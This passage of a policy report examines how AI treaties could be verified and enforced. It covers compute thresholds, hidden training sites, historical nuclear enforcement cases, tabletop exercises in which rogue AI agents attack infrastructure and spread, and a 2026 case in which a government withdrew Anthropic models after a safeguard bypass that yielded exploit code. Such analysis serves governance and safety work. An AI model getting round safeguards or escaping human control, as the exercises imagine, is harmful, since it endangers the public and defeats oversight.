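| Power sensors | Training disguised as other work | When the chips work, and perhaps details of the model | Prototype, tested on single chips |
| Slow outside connections | Nothing, but they obstruct large training runs | Almost nothing about the work | Idea close to existing technology |
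| Repeating parts of a training run | A false account of the training | Code and data, inside a trusted centre | Pilot under way; the trusted centre is still an idea |
| Network taps | Results of undeclared work leaving a site | Hashes, and selected data inside a sealed facility | Design; pilot under way |
| Cryptographic proofs | False claims about a particular calculation | In theory, only whether the claim is true | Research |
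| Confidential computing | A different model or code from the declared one | Little, if the chip is secure | On sale, but unproven against a state |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation, including hidden sites | Whatever staff decide to tell | Ready to use; reliability unknown |
| Satellites and spies | Mainly large hidden sites | Whatever the agency can find | In use |

The methods that are ready either count things or depend on people, while those that could inspect AI development without exposing secrets still need engineering. *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly concludes that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware but would need major investment to verify others. Scher and Thiergart rightly think that more access could often substitute for missing technology, but Coe and Vaynman expect governments to refuse to give that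 access.

### A treaty that puts the chips in declared sites

The most demanding design is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. They think AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction, and they want to halt its development, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

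A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI models. The limit is very low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows, and training today's leading models takes about 1,000 times the limit.

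To enforce this, the coalition would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. It would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, power use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Better devices could later reduce the number of inspections and allow more kinds of safe use.

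The choice of 16 makes arithmetic sense because, at the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, whereas 1,000 would take a month. The rule would also simplify inspections. Inspectors who found 50 advanced chips in an undeclared warehouse could establish a violation without knowing what the chips were doing.

The treaty also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence or undermine the checks, because better methods could make small training runs dangerous. This would be the most intrusive part to verify. A camera can show that a chip is still in its rack, but the coalition would have to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to find out what they are working on. Inspectors would be asking about unpublished ideas, which are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets.

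Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI abilities and the American lead, that it would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, and that inspections could expose sensitive information. They think it would work technically if governments adopted it today, but accept that the political will does not exist.

### Cheaper training and smaller sites

All these methods become less reliable as training needs fewer chips, but some much more so than others. Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals for AI agreements to see which part would fail first as a violation needed fewer chips. Monitoring at declared sites remains fairly reliable because every chip there is watched, however many a violation needs. Tracking new chips also remains reliable as long as few factories can make them. The search for hidden sites fails first, and it gets less attention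 in the proposals than monitoring at declared sites does.

Lower limits on training compute are harder to verify. To train a model with 10^27 operations in three months, a state would need about 320,000 H100s. A site with that many chips would use at least 300 megawatts, far above the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Hiding it would be extremely difficult, although a state could try to spread the work over many smaller sites. To reach 10^24 operations in a month, a state would need only 1,000 chips and about one megawatt, and could house them in an ordinary-looking building.

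As algorithms improve, smaller sites become dangerous. If training becomes twice as efficient every year, after three years 125 chips can do in a month what used to take 1,000. Governments that lower the limit to keep up will have to search for sites that use about as much power as a large shop.

Verification is therefore much more practical for an agreement about the largest training runs than for one that tries to keep every state below a fixed level of AI ability for decades. The first kind of agreement might still be useful, because it could give each government some warning of the other's biggest projects, which is the modest bargain Daley has in mind. But the warning has to come during training, because a check that exposes a forbidden run after the developer has copied the finished model comes too late to stop it.

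### A joint trial

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, an experiment that verification researchers often mention. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, treat it as a precedent for AI. Daley adds that an international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later went into the nuclear test-ban treaty. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with separate national exercises.

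Some of the equipment is already being built. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot of network taps and repeated calculations on a rack of H200s. Amodo is the engineering firm that hosted the H200 used in the power tests. Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. The article gives no results from either project, and Amodo has a commercial interest in the field.

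Neither project, as described, would answer the question of this section, because a trial has to measure secrecy as well as detection. American and Chinese engineers could each run a cluster with publicly available models, so that no real secrets were at stake, and add some invented ones, such as an unusual model design. Three contests would then take place:

- One team hides training runs at random times and changes its methods whenever the checkers catch it.
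- Another team receives everything the checkers' instruments recorded and tries to recover the invented secrets.
- Each country sets up a few small sites, and the other searches for them without help.

The two governments would have to agree beforehand on the pass marks, including how many false alarms to tolerate. If the checkers caught the hidden runs but the second team recovered the secrets, Coe and Vaynman's problem would remain. If both contests went well but nobody could find a site with 1,000 chips, the devices would be good enough for a limit on the largest training runs but not for one at 10^24. A bad result would be more informative than a good one, because each government would probably withhold its best cheating and spying methods from the trial.

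## Does a warning or a detected breach lead to action?

Even if engineers build instruments that can detect a hidden training run without exposing secrets, somebody still has to decide how to respond. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem for nuclear weapons in a 1961 article, *After Detection—What?* He argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if the state expects to lose more from the response than it gains by cheating.

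This adds one term to the earlier calculation of when cheating pays. Let p be the chance of catching a cheat, r the chance that other states then impose a penalty, G the gain from cheating and L the loss from the penalty. Cheating does not pay when:

p × r > G / (G + L)

If the gain equals the loss, p × r has to exceed 50% to deter cheating. If inspectors catch 90% of violations and governments always act on what they find, p × r is 90%, well above that threshold. If governments act on only half of the findings, p × r falls to 45% and cheating becomes worthwhile again.

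### After a breach

In 1992, international inspectors tested samples from North Korea and found that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. North Korea refused to let them into two suspect sites, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board reported it to the UN Security Council, which only urged it to cooperate. China opposed sanctions, and a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on the plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years and ended in a dispute over secret uranium enrichment. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, 14 years after the inspectors found the undeclared plutonium separation.

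Inspectors failed to detect Iran's hidden enrichment programme for well over a decade, until an exile group exposed two sites in 2002. The response was slow at first because European governments were trying to negotiate, and the IAEA's board did not report Iran to the Security Council until 2006. The Council then imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted tight limits in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, although inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, but it had prepared the attack well before the vote.

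In Syria, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors missed a nearly finished reactor. Israel found it through its own intelligence and bombed it in 2007. The agency's board reported Syria to the Security Council four years later, and the Council took no action.

Syria's chemical weapons are a clearer case of failed enforcement. After a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, an American threat of force led Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its declared stockpile. The Security Council resolved to impose measures if Syria broke its promises. Syria broke them, but Russia vetoed both sanctions and the renewal of the investigation that was assigning blame.

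These cases are famous because they went badly, so they make enforcement look less effective than it is. In 1983, American satellites detected a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that breached the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Soviet Union wanted further agreements on long-range weapons, so the United States could apply pressure without going to war, by making the radar's removal a condition of those agreements. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

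### The inspection that nobody demands

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection without waiting for the Security Council. There is no public record of a state doing so since the convention took effect in 1997.

The accuser takes most of the risk. If inspectors find nothing, the accused country can say the inspection cleared it, and it may retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own factories. A convincing accusation may also reveal intelligence sources. The accused country can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, which leaves time to clean up. Suppose a failed inspection would hurt the accuser twice as much as a successful one would help it. The accuser should then demand an inspection only if it thinks the chance of success is above two-thirds.

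States have had gentler options too. After the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, Britain asked the chemical weapons agency to help identify the poison instead of demanding an inspection in Russia.

Leklem and Maheshwari propose automatic triggers for an AI treaty, which would remove the need for an accuser. A monitoring network would check power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and voluntary readings from data centres for anomalies.

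False alarms would make inspections burdensome. If the network checked 500 large data centres every month and wrongly flagged 1% of them each time, it would order 60 unnecessary inspections a year. The American-Soviet missile treaties allowed at most 28 visits a year to declared bases. If there were also two real violations a year and the network caught both, only one inspection in 31 would find anything. Each visit would interrupt work and show foreigners the inside of a sensitive building. A hostile state could also create harmless anomalies on purpose to wear the inspectors out.

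The network could first ask the operator for an explanation. If that settled nine alarms out of ten, only six unnecessary inspections a year would remain, but a cheat would also have an explanation ready. False alarms do help in one way, because an inspection stops looking like an accusation once innocent sites are inspected regularly. Leklem and Maheshwari also propose routine visits to the most important sites, which would have the same effect at a more predictable cost.

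Enforcement remains political even with automatic triggers. Governments that don't want to confront a powerful state can set the threshold so high that nothing triggers an inspection, or ignore what the inspectors find.

### Rehearsing an AI emergency

Nobody has yet had to respond to a catastrophic loss of control over AI, so the closest evidence comes from exercises that simulate one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise held on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Participants played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors, including China. They first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference followed, then weaknesses in infrastructure, and finally hints that China might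 have achieved artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can match people at any intellectual task).

The teams struggled to verify the intelligence and agree on a proportionate response. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events. The institute concluded that existing ways of handling crises may not cope with the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. Its account omits the number of participants and each team's decisions, so it is more like testimony than a measurement of how the teams performed.

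RAND has documented its exercises more fully. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one scenario, which began in spring 2025. The 50 participants played the president's most senior security advisers. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the advisers learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

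What the participants wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had attacked, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had attacked, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If an AI agent had gone rogue, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

The government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Fear of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action. They also wanted to shut down the riskiest machines, but did not know which were the riskiest or whether the government could shut them down.

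European officials got stuck at an earlier point. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. The state had also funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The officials also had to rely on the company's own assessment of the risk. In the second half, a rival model appeared that anyone could download, and the government lost what leverage it had.

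RAND has run many more of these exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten, with 119 participants, on the accidental release of an AI-designed virus, and Girven counts 52 runs across nine scenarios. But the exercises mainly record what participants say they would need. People in a simulated crisis with no plan predictably ask for one, and this doesn't show that a plan would make them act sooner.

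RAND could test that by giving half the groups an agreed threshold and the other half none. If 80% of groups with a threshold acted in the first half of the game, compared with 40% of those without, 26 groups of each kind would very probably be enough to detect the difference. Players in a two-hour game may still act more readily than real ministers would, because they aren't risking their careers or their country's economy.

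### Preparedness on paper

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers improve detection by agreeing on what counts as loss of control and which signs to look for, developing standard tests, and tracking computing resources. It also recommends that developers write down their escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns.

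To contain an incident, developers would prepare measures they can apply quickly and adapt to the case. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and similar tools may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They also found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The European officials encountered much the same gap a year later.

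*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), published in November, gives some idea of how far governments have got. It compares 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation headquartered in Beijing.

| Arrangement | Countries where it is relatively stable |
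|---|---|
| Monitoring for signs of risk | 16 of 24 |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Cross-border notification and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Incident reporting and sharing of near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Control over deployment, including limits on permissions | 5 of 24 |

At least six countries therefore monitor for danger without a stable arrangement for responding to it. The true number of unprepared governments could be higher, because some published plans may never have been practised, or lower, because a government with a good secret plan would score badly.

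### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the American government acted on a warning before any known harm. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of cyber defenders. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving access to the models to any foreign national, including its own employees (Fortune, 2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

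Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that all of them could write the same code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

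The department issued the order under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department sends such letters fairly regularly, for example about chips for China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

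Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis for the order novel and uncertain. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by a set list of countries, yet the order covered all foreigners and did not explain which military use Fable made possible. It is also doubtful that Anthropic exported anything, because users who send Fable questions never receive the model. The government could answer that users can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions, but under the department's own rules, potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

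Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. Under the order's terms, an American criminal could have kept using Fable, but a security team at a British hospital could not.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call, and that such letters don't need other departments' approval. The Atlantic Council cites an unnamed White House official who said the government turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate.

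Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) supports a legal power to block unsafe models but objects that this order was neither transparent nor grounded in technical facts. Anthropic says the government gave only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that the same standard would halt nearly all new frontier models. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two members of Congress from each party asked whether other models had the same ability and what would get the order lifted. A critic in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was not seriously worried about the model and was continuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. If so, the case is weak evidence of how governments respond to warnings.

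On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. In return for the end of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

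The government acted quickly, but possibly on a false alarm, and it published no assessment that outsiders could check. Anthropic says the department's testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. On 27 June, while Fable was still switched off, OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue despite the alert that came two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

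The order may also change how companies treat later warnings. Kessler told the committee that developers now know his bureau has tools to use if they don't voluntarily give the government early access. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Sam Altman said he did not mind extensive testing but disliked the government choosing the customers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. A threat can make companies cooperate, but an unpredictable one can also make a researcher hesitate to report a flaw, since the report might take a product away from millions of people.

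Two proposals would make the next response more predictable. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale that rates a bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to use and discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's method would score low on added ability. De Mooy (2026) suggests in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government publish the thresholds that trigger a review but keep its tests secret. The government did this for encryption, where companies could look up the key length that made a product subject to controls. The White House has chosen to keep its framework for reviewing models secret.

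### What made action more likely

| Case | Who could act | What they had agreed beforehand | Cost to the decision-maker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium, 1993 | Security Council, subject to vetoes | To report a breach, with no set penalty | Risk of war | Negotiated freeze the next year |
| Syria's reactor, 2007 | Israel's government | Nothing with Syria | Some risk of war | Bombing |
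| Syria's chemical attacks after 2013 | Security Council, subject to vetoes | To impose measures after a breach | For Russia, harm to an ally | Vetoes |
| Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | Commerce Secretary | No public threshold | One letter; the company and its users bore most of the cost | Withdrawal the same day |
| OpenAI's alert, June 2026 | On-call staff | No public rule | Interrupting a test | Test continued |

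Having a decision-maker who can act without anyone else's consent seems to help most. Israel and the Commerce Department could both act alone, while a single veto was enough to stop the Security Council. But this authority is of little use if the person who holds it misreads the warning. OpenAI's staff could have advised stopping the test and would have lost little by doing so, but they did not because they thought the alert was harmless.

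Acting was easier for the government in June 2026 because the burden fell on others, but this also gave it little reason to be careful. It could have asked Anthropic for a new filter by a fixed date and shut the models down only if the company missed it.

The evidence that prior commitments lead to action is mixed. The IAEA's board did report North Korea, Iran and Syria to the Security Council, as its rules required, although it took years to report Iran. The Council's promise to punish Syria failed because each member could still vote against punishment. The Commerce Department acted without a published threshold. Commitments seem to work until someone can again choose whether to act, which favours rules that take effect unless a named person stops them. Under OpenAI's new practice, for example, a severe alert leads to a pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

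Five cases are too few to establish any of this. Three features, each present or absent, can combine in eight ways, so most combinations have one example or none. The Fable case had both freedom to act alone and a low cost, so it can't show which one mattered. The table also omits warnings that officials dealt with quietly, which may be the ones where the system worked.
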